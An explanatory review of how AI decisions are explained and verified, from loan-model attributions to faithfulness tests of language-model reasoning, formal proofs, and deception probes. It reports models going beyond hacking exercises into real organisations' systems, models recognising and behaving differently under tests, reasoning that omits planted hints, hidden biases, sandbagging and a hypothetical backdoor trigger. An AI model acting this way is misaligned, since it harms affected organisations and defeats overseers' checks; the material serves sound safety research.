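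Someone who wants to reapply therefore needs the counterfactual, provided they can act on it. Nobody can undo a late payment, so the advice may be to wait until it drops off the record. Rudin adds that the best advice depends on which change is easiest for that person. One applicant may find it easier to save money and another to get a better-paid job, and lenders rarely know which is easier for a given applicant. Giving several counterfactuals, as Wachter and colleagues suggest, partly solves this. Inputs can also affect one another. A new job may raise someone's income but shorten their time with an employer, and a search that treats the two as independent will miss this. The lender may also replace the model before the applicant reapplies.

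An applicant who wants to contest the refusal also needs a list of the inputs that affected the score, so that they can check each one for errors. Attribution can help to produce this list. The applicant cannot learn from the counterfactual above, for example, that the lender used income. A separate counterfactual for each disputed item, found by running the model with the corrected value, then shows whether the error mattered. In this case, correcting any error in the record of late payments would have led to approval, but the lender would still have refused after correcting the income figure.

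### When attribution methods disagree

Real models have more inputs than this one, and attribution methods often rank them differently. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies, and 21 had often run into this. One described a loan refusal in which the applicant's bankruptcy counted towards the refusal according to one method and against it according to another. The data scientists cared about which inputs came top, in what order, and whether each pushed the result up or down. Almost none minded differences in the numbers themselves, such as 0.23 from LIME and 0.20 from SHAP for income.

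Krishna and colleagues defined measures for these concerns. Feature agreement is the share of the top k inputs that two explanations have in common. Rank agreement counts an input only if it has the same position in both. For example, if one explanation ranks the top three inputs as debt, residence, missed payments and another ranks them as missed payments, debt, residence, feature agreement is 1 and rank agreement is 0.

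They compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on models for criminal risk, credit risk, news topics and images. The methods generally disagreed more on the credit data, which has 20 inputs, than on the criminal risk data, which has seven. They also disagreed at least as much on neural networks as on a simple statistical model. On news articles, rank agreement was mostly below 0.1. On images, LIME and SHAP ranked large patches in much the same way, with a correlation of 0.90, but two methods that score individual pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

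Krishna and colleagues showed researchers and data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

LIME and SHAP can give different numbers for the same applicant because they use different comparisons, so a disagreement between them does not prove that either is wrong. But the disagreement lets the lender choose which explanation to give, and the party that supplies a post-hoc explanation can manipulate it.

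*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree about them more often. This would make explanations more consistent, but methods that agree can still mislead the applicant.

### What attribution cannot guarantee

Some limits remain even with a better method of the same kind. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods with two properties. A method is complete if its shares add up to the difference between the model's output and the reference output. It is linear if, whenever a model simply adds up separate effects, each input gets the share it would get on its own. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, a popular method for neural networks.

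An applicant cannot tell from an input's share whether increasing that input would raise or lower their predicted risk. Suppose a model uses only income, and gives an applicant a risk of 0.30 and the reference group an average risk of 0.20. Completeness requires income's share to be 0.10. Earning slightly more could lower this applicant's risk in one such model and raise it in another, yet income's share would be 0.10 in both.

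Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this happens very generally. For any share and any behaviour close to the applicant, a sufficiently flexible set of models contains one that has both. Suppose someone uses the share to decide between two possible behaviours, for example whether raising an input increases or decreases the risk. Their test has a specificity, the rate at which it correctly accepts the first behaviour, and a sensitivity, the rate at which it correctly detects the second. In the worst case,

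specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

which is no better than tossing a coin. The proof needs inputs that vary continuously, though Bilodeau and colleagues think it would extend to inputs with more than a few distinct values. It does not cover the loan case, with its two yes-or-no facts, but it does cover most neural networks that use incomes and debts.

A worst case may be rare in practice, so the researchers also ran experiments. They trained ten neural networks on each dataset and used attributions to guess whether raising an input would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than chance. Simpler methods, including LIME, that look only at the model's behaviour near the case being explained sometimes did better on tables of data, but no method did much better than chance on images.

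Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times to find out. An applicant who asks whether a higher income would help can get an answer from a few runs with higher incomes. Counterfactual explanations use this reasoning, which requires no theory of how to divide the risk among the inputs.

Correlated inputs cause another difficulty. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that no ranking of such inputs can at once be faithful to each model, stable when a company retrains the model, and complete, meaning that it puts every input above or below every other. If two inputs carry much the same information, some equally good models will rely more on the first and others more on the second, so a faithful ranking must change with the model.

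The paper's example is a credit model that uses income and the ratio of debt to income. If a lender retrained it 20 times, changing only the random numbers used in training, SHAP could rank income first in about half of the versions and the debt ratio first in the rest. The paper found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. Averaging over 25 or more retrained models makes the ranking much more stable, but interchangeable inputs then tie.

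The result concerns an input's importance across a whole model, so it is only indirect evidence about the reasons for one refusal. Averaging may not suit a refused applicant, because only one model refused them and both *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* and Regulation B require an account of what happened. If that model relied on income, income was a true reason, even if another version would have relied on debt. The instability matters more to someone who reapplies after the lender has retrained the model, or to anyone who takes the stated reason as a fact about creditworthiness.

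### Whether explanations help people decide

A faithful explanation may not improve anyone's decisions. Krishna and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which supposedly interpretable models made people worse at noticing and correcting the models' mistakes, and in which data scientists misunderstood the standard explanation tools and could not use them well to find faults.

Several papers from 2026 test a narrower property called simulatability, which is whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do. In the usual test, a person or another model sees an input, the model's answer and a slightly different input, then predicts the new answer, first without the explanation and then with it. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) applies this test to both human users and language models, and *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses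 it to compare attributions put into words with reasons that the model itself writes.

Being better able to predict the model's decisions would help an applicant who wants to know what to change. It would help a loan officer less, because the officer has to decide when to override the model and may predict a refusal perfectly without knowing whether it is right. Evidence on simulatability (how well people can predict a model's output) therefore cannot establish whether explanations lead to better lending decisions.

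### Asking a language model for its reasons

If the lender uses a language model, it can ask the model for reasons in plain English. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. To test whether this text is faithful, researchers need to know what changed an answer. They can do this by planting a hint that changes it.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes a 2025 test in which Chen and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to one of the options. When a model switched to the hinted option, they checked whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that acknowledged it.

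Young repeated the test on 12 models with public weights, using 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted option in 10,276 cases. Young judged their reasoning in two ways. Claude Sonnet 4 decided whether the reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint, and separately, a program searched for tell-tale phrases and passed unclear cases to a panel of three models.

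| Model | Acknowledged the hint, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | According to phrase search and panel | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.6% | +7.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 94.7% | +9.8 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81.0% | 71.9% | −9.1 |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 75.3% | 96.0% | +20.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 94.8% | +20.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 73.1% | 91.2% | +18.1 |
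| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 98.9% | +30.6 |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 62.8% | 75.1% | +12.3 |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 60.9% | 67.4% | +6.5 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 56.9% | 80.2% | +23.3 |
| QwQ-32B | 56.3% | 66.5% | +10.2 |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 37.1% | −2.6 |

The models differ widely, and size explains little of the difference. The measurements are also uncertain. For Qwen3.5-27B, the two ways of judging the same text give results more than 30 points apart. DeepSeek-R1's 74.8% is nearly double the figure from Chen and colleagues, and Young attributes the gap to more explicit hints, a looser standard of acknowledgement and possibly a changed model. Young also ran each question only once with each hint, so some answers may have moved to the hinted option by chance, leaving the model nothing to acknowledge. The results show that omissions are common, but the percentages are not fixed properties of the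 models.

How often models acknowledged a hint also depended on the kind of hint. According to Claude Sonnet 4, they acknowledged a leaked answer key 79.4% of the time, an expert's supposed opinion 53.9% of the time, and a claim that they had given the same answer before 35.5% of the time.

An applicant would probably see even less than these figures suggest, because a lender is likely to send only the model's final answer and keep the reasoning. Using a rougher keyword search, Young found the hint mentioned in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the hint appeared in 93% of the reasoning and none of the final answers. The reasoning a lender keeps may therefore be better evidence about a refusal than the explanation it sends.

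### Testing stated reasons by changing the input

Planted hints are artificial, and a lender wants to know what influences decisions on ordinary applications. Arcuschin and colleagues, who found the religion and tone effects in lending, designed their method for this purpose. A language model first reads 30 sample applications and suggests features that might influence a decision. The model under test then decides on pairs of applications that differ in one of these features.

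Only pairs with different decisions count as evidence. If b pairs go one way and c the other, a standard statistical test calculates

(b − c)² / (b + c)

In Tripathy and Buckmann's mortgage experiment, the 22 split pairs divided 12 to 10, so the test statistic is 4/22, or about 0.18. Researchers normally treat a result as more than chance only if it exceeds 3.84, and Arcuschin and colleagues set a stricter standard because they test many features. They report a feature as an unstated influence if it meets that standard and the model cites it as a reason in no more than 30% of the split pairs.

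The method was tested on a model secretly instructed to favour or disfavour certain features and to hide this in its reasoning. It detected 85% of these hidden biases, and correctly did not flag any bias that the model had been told to state openly. The method can find only influences that a person or a model suggests, and it can miss cases in which the reasoning cites a stand-in for the real factor.

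The models varied in what they disclosed. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast discussed one race-related feature in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. But Grok sometimes mentioned an applicant's background only to dismiss it as irrelevant to the loan, and that claim also needs testing. Training a model to reason at length did not clearly reduce unstated biases. On loan applications, the researchers found as many in QwQ-32B, which was trained this way, as in a similar model without such training.

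Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reached a more favourable conclusion with the two-stage prediction test. They asked 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, for decisions and explanations in cases such as whether a patient had heart disease. Other models then predicted what each would decide about a similar case, which differed in at most two respects. The measure was the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

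(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, an explanation that raised accuracy from 70% to 79% would provide 30% of the possible improvement. The models' own explanations provided between 11% and 37%. They also helped more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, which suggests that a model's explanation of itself contains some information that other models lack.

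But 5% to 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models got the next answer wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, and gave the principle of not taking active measures as its reason. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve.

Mayne and colleagues found that explanations in their income task misled most often when education or occupation changed. Changes in race or sex made no noticeable difference. This finding is compatible with the hidden biases that Arcuschin and colleagues found. A bias that changes the approval rate by four percentage points leaves most decisions unchanged, so an explanation that omits it can still predict the model's decisions well. The explanation would be wrong for the few applicants whose result the bias changed.

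A lender can apply both lessons to a single refusal. If the model's stated reason is low income, the lender can raise the income in the application and rerun it several times. In the worked example the applicant would still be above the limit, so low income alone would not explain the refusal. The lender should also change details missing from the explanation, such as religion or tone, because testing only the stated reason cannot reveal an unstated one.

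## What it takes to verify that a model is safe

A lender can learn a good deal about a refused application by rerunning it with different details. But the financial supervisor wants to know about applications that nobody has submitted yet. How hard it is to verify a claim about those applications depends on the claim's logical form.

The easiest thing to show is that a model has a property, because one good example is enough. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported on a hacking exercise in which Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and took actions that affected real people and organisations.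 One such run would have shown that the model can behave this way.

A claim about how often a model does something needs statistics. Nine runs in 43 is 21%, but that rate comes from one exercise under unusual conditions and would be a poor guide to how often the model oversteps when assessing a mortgage.

The hardest claim to verify is that a model lacks a property on every input in some range. A single counterexample refutes it, so testing can prove it only by covering the whole range. The loan model with two yes-or-no facts has four possible applications, and running all of them is enough to prove that the lender never refuses an applicant without late payments. With 40 such facts, there would be more than a trillion applications. A language model that reads letters has more possible inputs than anyone could run, so proving a claim about all of them requires a method that doesn't check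 each one individually.

Explanations of single decisions do not provide such a proof. Barez and colleagues, in the survey mentioned earlier, imagine a web service whose language model reveals an administrator's password only when the prompt begins with a secret trigger. Even perfectly faithful explanations of this model's ordinary answers would not mention the trigger, because it played no part in those answers. A counterfactual explanation covers slightly more, since it also describes a neighbouring input, but most neighbours of ordinary prompts are also ordinary.

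### What a clean test record shows

Suppose the supervisor tests 3,000 applications, drawn at random from those the lender receives, and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of a clean record in n independent tests is

(1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.1% and n = 3,000 this is about 0.0497. A model with a failure rate above 0.1% would therefore have produced a clean record less than 5% of the time, which is what statisticians mean by 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the failure rate at this confidence level is 3 divided by the number of clean tests. To lower that limit to one in a million, the supervisor would need three million clean tests. A lender that decides a million applications a year could pass all 3,000 tests and still make about a thousand bad decisions a year.

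Even that limit depends on conditions that are easy to break. If the 3,000 applications are 30 applications reworded 100 times each, they may be worth little more than 30 independent tests, and the limit rises to nearly 10%. If the supervisor's check detects only half of the failures, the limit doubles to 0.2%. The limit also holds only for applications like those tested, so if the lender starts accepting applications in another language, the record is no longer good evidence.

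A model that recognises tests breaks the last condition, and more testing can't fix this. Suppose the model recognises 2,700 of the 3,000 tests and behaves safely in all of them. Only the other 300 are evidence about its ordinary behaviour, so the limit is 1%. If it recognises all 3,000, the tests set no limit, and the supervisor usually doesn't know which case applies. This problem occurs in practice. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misalignment in Anthropic's tests because it recognised them as tests.

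Believing that it is in a test could also make a model behave worse. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during hacking exercises. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. These cases don't show how often the models would break into systems they knew were real.

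### What a proof covers and what it costs

Formal verification of a neural network is a mathematical proof that its output satisfies a stated condition for every input in a stated set. In the most common version the set is a small neighbourhood. If f is the model and x an application, the proof shows that

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ within a distance ε of x

A lender might prove in this way that changing an applicant's income by less than £500 would not alter the decision. The proof covers every income in that range without running the model on any of them, but it applies only to that applicant. A global proof covers the whole range of applications.

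The computation needed to verify a network can grow exponentially with its size. Many networks consist of units that pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. For any fixed set of units passing numbers on, the whole network reduces to a linear formula, which is easy to check. But n units can be on or off in 2ⁿ combinations, which for 300 units is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Good software rules out many combinations early, but in the worst case the number left to check still grows exponentially. Faster methods overestimate the range of each layer's outputs and use it to calculate the range for the next layer. If the final range satisfies the condition, the proof is finished. If it doesn't, the result is inconclusive, because either the network breaks the condition or the ranges were too wide.

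The safety condition must also be stated mathematically. This is easy for a condition like "changing the entry for race never changes the decision" when the model's input is a table. But nobody has a satisfactory formula for "the model does not deceive anyone", so that condition cannot yet be proved.

### Shortening a proof by understanding the model

Someone who knows how a network works may be able to verify it without checking most of the cases. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this idea on a very small transformer, the type of network behind language models. Their transformer reads four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and has to output the largest. They trained 151 versions, which were right 99.92% of the time on average.

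The goal was to prove a lower limit on each model's accuracy over all possible sequences. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, so it is just possible to run the model on every one. This brute-force proof requires no understanding of how the model works and gives the exact accuracy, but it takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations. Each extra number in the sequence would multiply the number of cases by 64.

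Gross and colleagues then worked out how the models do the task. A transformer's attention mechanism sets how much weight each item in the input gets. In these models the weight depends almost entirely on the size of the number, and each increase of one multiplies it by about 3.4. Given 12, 30, 31 and 7, a typical model would give 31 about 3.4 times as much weight as 30 and almost none to the others. A second part of the network copies the heavily weighted numbers to the output. The order of the numbers and a direct route that bypasses attention have little effect.

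The first reduction in computation comes from the way attention combines the numbers. Attention takes a kind of weighted average, so a mixture of two distracting numbers can't push the model further towards a wrong answer than the worse of them would alone. To show that a model is right about 10, 40, 25, 30, it is enough to check sequences that keep 40 as the largest number and 30 as the last, and that never mix 10 with 25. The number of cases now grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, however long the sequence is. This proof takes about 2²⁵ operations, about four million times fewer than brute force, and guarantees an accuracy of at least 95.31%.

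To shorten the proof further, Gross and colleagues used the finding that attention depends on size. They grouped all numbers well below the largest and assumed every member was as distracting as the worst. They also replaced the full table of attention scores with its one dominant pattern, in which larger numbers score higher. That pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next one, but the remainder isn't zero, and a proof has to assume that whatever it leaves out does as much damage as possible.

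| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% (exact) |
| Check only unmixed sequences | 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
| Also group the small numbers | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, taking each part's worst case separately | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Also simplify attention and the direct route | 2²¹ | 61.0% |
| The same, with cruder limits on what is left out | 2²² | 0.0003% |

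The drop from 70.2% to 34.9% occurs because the proof takes each part of the network's worst case separately, even when no input could produce those worst cases together. Suppose one part takes 5 points off the correct answer when the largest number is 10 and adds 5 when it is 50, while another part does the reverse. Their effects always cancel, but such a proof would assume a loss of 10 points. Gross and colleagues avoided much of this overestimate by moving whatever the parts had in common into one of them before looking for the worst case.

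The proof in the bottom row guarantees only about 57 correct sequences out of 16.8 million, which is useless. The guarantee is this weak because the proof must assume that small errors reinforce each other unless someone can show why they don't. In practice, the errors mostly cancel. Gross and colleagues think there may often be no short explanation for this cancellation, and they see that as the main obstacle to larger proofs.

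The results do support the central idea. Proofs that used more understanding were shorter, and among proofs of similar length, the guarantee was better for models that more closely matched the simplified description. The method can therefore also grade explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes this in general terms, with a program that takes the model's weights and a proposed explanation and returns a worst-case limit on performance. A vague or mistaken explanation results in a poor limit.

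The proofs are hard to recommend, though, as a way of checking this particular model. Someone who ran 3,000 random sequences and saw two mistakes could say with 95% confidence that the error rate was below about 0.2%, whereas the 95.31% proof guarantees only that it is below 5%. Few supervisors would accept a so much looser bound in order to have certainty. The proof also covers only the average, so the model could still give about 787,000 wrong answers, and the proof wouldn't show where they are.

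Two years later the approach had become more general without becoming practical. Researchers had been writing each proof by hand for one model and one task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how, in principle, to construct one from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that describes many layers of a network with a single set of components. The proof tracks how far this description could stray from the real activations:

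error after a layer ≤ K × error before it + new error in that layer

where K is the most that the layer can magnify a difference. If K were 2 at every layer, an error could grow a millionfold over 20 layers. Much of the new error arises because a layer can treat two components together differently from each on its own, just as the loan model added extra risk for applicants with both low income and late payments.

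The paper's main experiments use a model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories. Keeping only the strongest component at each unit preserved 10% of a layer's performance with an ordinary crosscoder and about 60% with one trained to reduce these interactions. This training makes the description easier to reason with. The resulting limits are informative for a single layer, but too loose to guarantee anything about the whole model, even one this small. A proof about a commercial language model was therefore a long way off in mid-2026.

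### Failing to find a mechanism

Without a proof, an investigator can search the model for a mechanism that would produce the behaviour. Finding one can show that the model is capable of the behaviour, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence that it isn't. Barez and colleagues give the example of a team that examines 30% of a model's computations and reports no deception circuit (a set of connected components that produces deceptive behaviour), when there may be one in the other 70%.

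How much should such a search reassure anyone? Suppose the investigator first thought there was a 10% chance that the model contained the circuit, that it was equally likely to be anywhere, and that the search would recognise it on sight. A clean search then lowers the chance to

(0.10 × 0.70) / (0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90) ≈ 7%

With 90% coverage it would fall to about 1%. Both figures are optimistic, since no search recognises everything. There is also no agreed way to measure how much of a model's computation has been examined, and the real share may be tiny. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that the company had found over 30 million features (recognisable concepts) in a medium-sized model, but that even a small model might contain a billion or more. On those numbers, the company had found about 3% of the model's features at best.

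High coverage would not be enough if the tool misdescribed what it covered. A sparse autoencoder can reproduce a model's activations accurately but compute them differently from the model. Its components may have sensible labels that don't match what they do, so a team that checks the 1,000 most suspicious-looking ones can miss an innocuous-looking one that contributes to deception. Even if a circuit fully accounts for the test cases, a backup can take over in other cases. For the same reasons, Barez and colleagues warn against declaring a model safe because a simplified stand-in for it appears safe.

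Even careful work on tiny networks has needed correcting. Barez and colleagues describe how one group explained the algorithm networks learn for certain mathematical operations, a second argued that this explanation was incomplete and offered an alternative, and a third showed that both were incomplete. *Interactions between crosscoder features* adds that the more detailed explanation produced a tighter proof of the same length. This was a useful check, but nobody can yet run it on a large model.

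Searches of behaviour have the same weakness. Anthropic first looked for break-ins like those described above in about 141,000 transcripts in which Claude might have had internet access, and found three. It had missed a group of such transcripts, which it came across in August 2026 and which contained a fourth break-in. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for traces of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude read the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. It found nothing else as serious. This is far better evidence than the first search, but the scan would have filtered out any incident that left no such trace before Claude saw it.

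Barez and colleagues' proposed remedy is mostly a change in wording. They want reports to state what share of the behaviours, features or computations the team examined, with which tools, and what those tools are known to miss. Readers can weigh a claim such as "We found no deception circuit among the 10% of components with the highest attribution scores." Barez and colleagues also want any search to be accompanied by behavioural tests, attempts to provoke the behaviour and, where possible, formal verification.

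### Whether to aim for guarantees

Researchers disagree about how much of this gap interpretability can close. Amodei hopes for a "brain scan" that would be highly likely to find a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive or seek power, and that companies would use when testing their most capable models before release. In 2025 Anthropic aimed for interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027, though Amodei was only willing to bet on a mature version within five to ten years. The argument for such a scan is that behaviour is bad evidence about deception in particular, because a deceptive model can answer questions as an honest one would.

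A scan of this kind would support a statistical claim. Researchers could test the scan by planting problems in models and counting how many it finds. But the count would measure only how well the scan finds planted problems, and problems that arise by accident in training might look quite different.

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, has moved away from near-complete understanding as a goal. In 2025 Nanda said that fully reverse-engineering a model to be sure it contains no deception was a narrow reason for doing interpretability, and that the field would not solve safety by itself. Nanda did not say that guarantees are impossible, but the work Nanda prefers doesn't depend on them. For example, if a model put a serious security hole into important monitoring code, its developers would need to know whether it was confused or malicious, and they might find out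 by investigating closely. They would need a well-supported claim about one event, which is much easier to establish than a claim about everything a model might do.

Others still pursue complete reverse-engineering, which Barez and colleagues call ambitious interpretability. It appeals to them because a dangerous mechanism can be in any part of a model that remains unexplained, so only a complete explanation would rule it out. Critics usually object that this may never be feasible for a large model, and that waiting for it would delay useful systems when partial understanding and good safeguards might be enough. Barez and colleagues largely accept this objection for ordinary services, but not for high-stakes uses.

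Much of the disagreement is about whether the unexplained remainder is harmless noise. Gross and colleagues assume the worst possible errors in their proofs, which is why their guarantees become very weak, and they suggest that future work might assume typical errors instead. This would give much tighter bounds, and it seems reasonable for a network that finds the largest of four numbers. It is riskier for a model that may contain a secret trigger, because a trigger is rare and structured and would not behave like typical noise. On the evidence so far, Nanda's more modest aim is the realistic one for current models, but achieving it would not assure a supervisor that something *never* happens.

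### How strong a claim the evidence supports

The most developed safety claims about a real model are worded as probabilities. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues, among other things, that the company's models are "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that is present in most situations and unknown to the company. Misalignment here means goals or tendencies that the developers did not intend. The report supports this claim with four arguments, which concern earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the training these models received, and tests of the models themselves. It uses weaker wording for each argument, either "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

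Several weak arguments can add up to a strong one, but only if they don't fail together. Two checks that each miss a problem 30% of the time will both miss it 9% of the time if their mistakes are unrelated, but 30% of the time if they always make the same mistakes. A model that recognises when it is being tested could defeat many checks at once, and Anthropic's risk report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. The report rates the overall risk of this kind as "low", up from "very low" in the previous report, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

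METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, published its assessment of this argument in October as *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low. But they called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell.

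The review was fairly light. The reviewers checked the report's argument using only Anthropic's internal version of it, without independent access to the models. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted what they wrote, though it redacted nothing and they did not change their conclusions. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal view, thinks this sort of checking comes too early. Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) argues that companies' safety claims are too imprecise to verify or disprove. It is hard even to tell whether a good score on an alignment benchmark reflects a safer model or one that has learned to do well on the benchmark. Cotra would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can.

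Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that the risk was low, mainly because they thought the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training. It is often easier to support the claim that a model could not cause a catastrophe than the claim that it would not, since testers can measure a model's abilities on hard tasks, provided that it is trying. But each more capable model needs a new assessment, and at some point the answer will have to depend on what the model is inclined to do.

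## Auditing a model by reading its internal activity

When a model recognises behavioural tests, an auditor who can read its activations has another source of evidence, because activations can carry information that never reaches the model's written answer. An audit that uses them usually has six steps:

1. State the suspected property. "The model is deceptive" is too vague to test. "The model reports that its code passed tests which the code failed" is specific enough.
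2. Choose a method of reading activations.
3. Collect the activations. The auditor decides which conversations to run, which layers to record, and at which tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model processes).
4. Form a hypothesis about what the activations show.
5. Confirm it by an independent method, such as changing the prompt, steering the model or searching its training data.
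6. Report how much the audit covered.

An auditor with no particular suspicion has to skip the first step and hope to find something to test in the activations. This limits which methods they can use.

### Training a probe to detect deception

Barez and colleagues write that probes had their heyday from 2016 to 2019, when researchers used them to look for properties such as sentence length and grammatical categories in a layer's activations. Auditors now use the same technique to look for deception.

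A linear probe is about the simplest classifier there is. It multiplies each number in an activation h by a weight, adds up the results, and turns the total into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

To train it, researchers collect activations from examples that they have labelled deceptive (y = 1) or honest (y = 0). They then find the weights w and the constant b that minimise

−Σ [ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ] + λ‖w‖²

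The first part is small when the probe gives deceptive examples a high probability and honest ones a low probability. The second part penalises large weights, which makes the probe less likely to fit chance patterns in the training examples. The language model itself doesn't change. Since a response has many tokens, the researchers also need a rule for combining the token scores, such as taking the average.

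Researchers often evaluate a probe by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random deceptive example higher than a random honest one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect probe gets 1. For practical use, they also set a threshold that gives a tolerable rate of false alarms and count how many deceptive examples score above it.

In 2025 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, trained several probes on Llama 3.3 70B. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), they tested the probes on situations unlike the training examples, including one in which the model concealed insider trading and another in which it deliberately underperformed on a safety evaluation. The basic probe above was the best of them at telling deceptive responses from unrelated text. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for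 Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) rebuilt it at layer 22 and matched the original result on role-playing scenarios, with an AUROC of 0.963. The probe caught 86.7% of deceptive responses at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

A probe can score well by detecting something that merely accompanied deception in the examples. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested for this by giving the same Llama model personas that answer contrary to fact. One of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probes had an AUROC of 0.862 when each answer appeared under the prompt that had produced it. When true and false answers both appeared under the same persona prompt, the AUROC fell to 0.438, slightly worse than guessing. The probe was apparently reacting to the persona more than to the falsehood. A version trained on role-play fell only from 0.941 to 0.819, but it scored 0.393 on a test that used compliance as a confounder.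 A third version, trained only on the answers "Yes" and "No" to the question "Are you being deceptive?", scored 0.956 on the compliance test and 0.196 on the persona test.

AUROC can also make a probe look better than it is, because it averages over every possible threshold, including many that would raise far too many false alarms. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports a probe for falsification by AI agents with an AUROC of 0.979, higher than the one above. At a false-alarm rate of 2%, the probe caught 56.8% of falsifications, and at 1% it caught only 18.9%. Those false-alarm rates are per turn, and an agent may take many turns. If mistakes on different turns were independent, an honest run of 20 turns would have about a one in three chance of setting off at least one alarm at the 2% setting.

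The agents in that experiment were Gemini models, but the activations came from GLM-4.7-Flash, a different model that processed the same transcripts. This is useful for an outsider without access to Gemini's weights, but the probe detects what GLM represents about the transcript, which may differ from what happened inside Gemini.

### When almost every alarm is false

Even a very good probe raises mostly false alarms if deception is rare. Suppose a model gives a million responses, of which 100 are deceptive, and a probe detects 95% of deceptive responses with a false-alarm rate of 1%. It raises 95 true alarms. It also raises false alarms on 1% of the 999,900 honest responses, which is 9,999. The share of alarms that are real is

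95 / (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%

For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,000.

The probe is still useful as a first filter. About one in 106 of the 10,094 responses it flags is deceptive, compared with one in 10,000 of all responses. An auditor could put the flagged responses through a slower check. If that check were as accurate as the probe and its mistakes were unrelated to the probe's, about 90 true alarms and 100 false ones would remain, which a small team could read. If both checks mistook fiction for deception, many more false alarms would remain.

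Probes suit auditing because they take very little computation to run. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* cites a 2025 probe by McKenzie and colleagues that detects high-stakes conversations, such as those about investments. The probe performed about as well as language models fine-tuned for the same task while using up to a million times less computation.

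The number of alarms alone doesn't show whether the model ever deceives, so someone has to examine the flagged responses. An honest model would set off about 10,000 alarms in a million responses, give or take about a hundred by chance, and 10,094 is within that range.

### Searching for the unexpected with sparse autoencoders

An auditor can't train a probe for a problem that nobody has thought of, but can use an SAE, which splits an activation into pieces:

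h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed direction that the SAE learned in training, usually called a feature, and each a measures how active that feature is. For any one activation, nearly all of the a's are zero. An auditor can run the SAE on a worrying transcript, list the most active features and read their labels. The auditor can also run it on two versions of a model and look for the features whose activity changed most.

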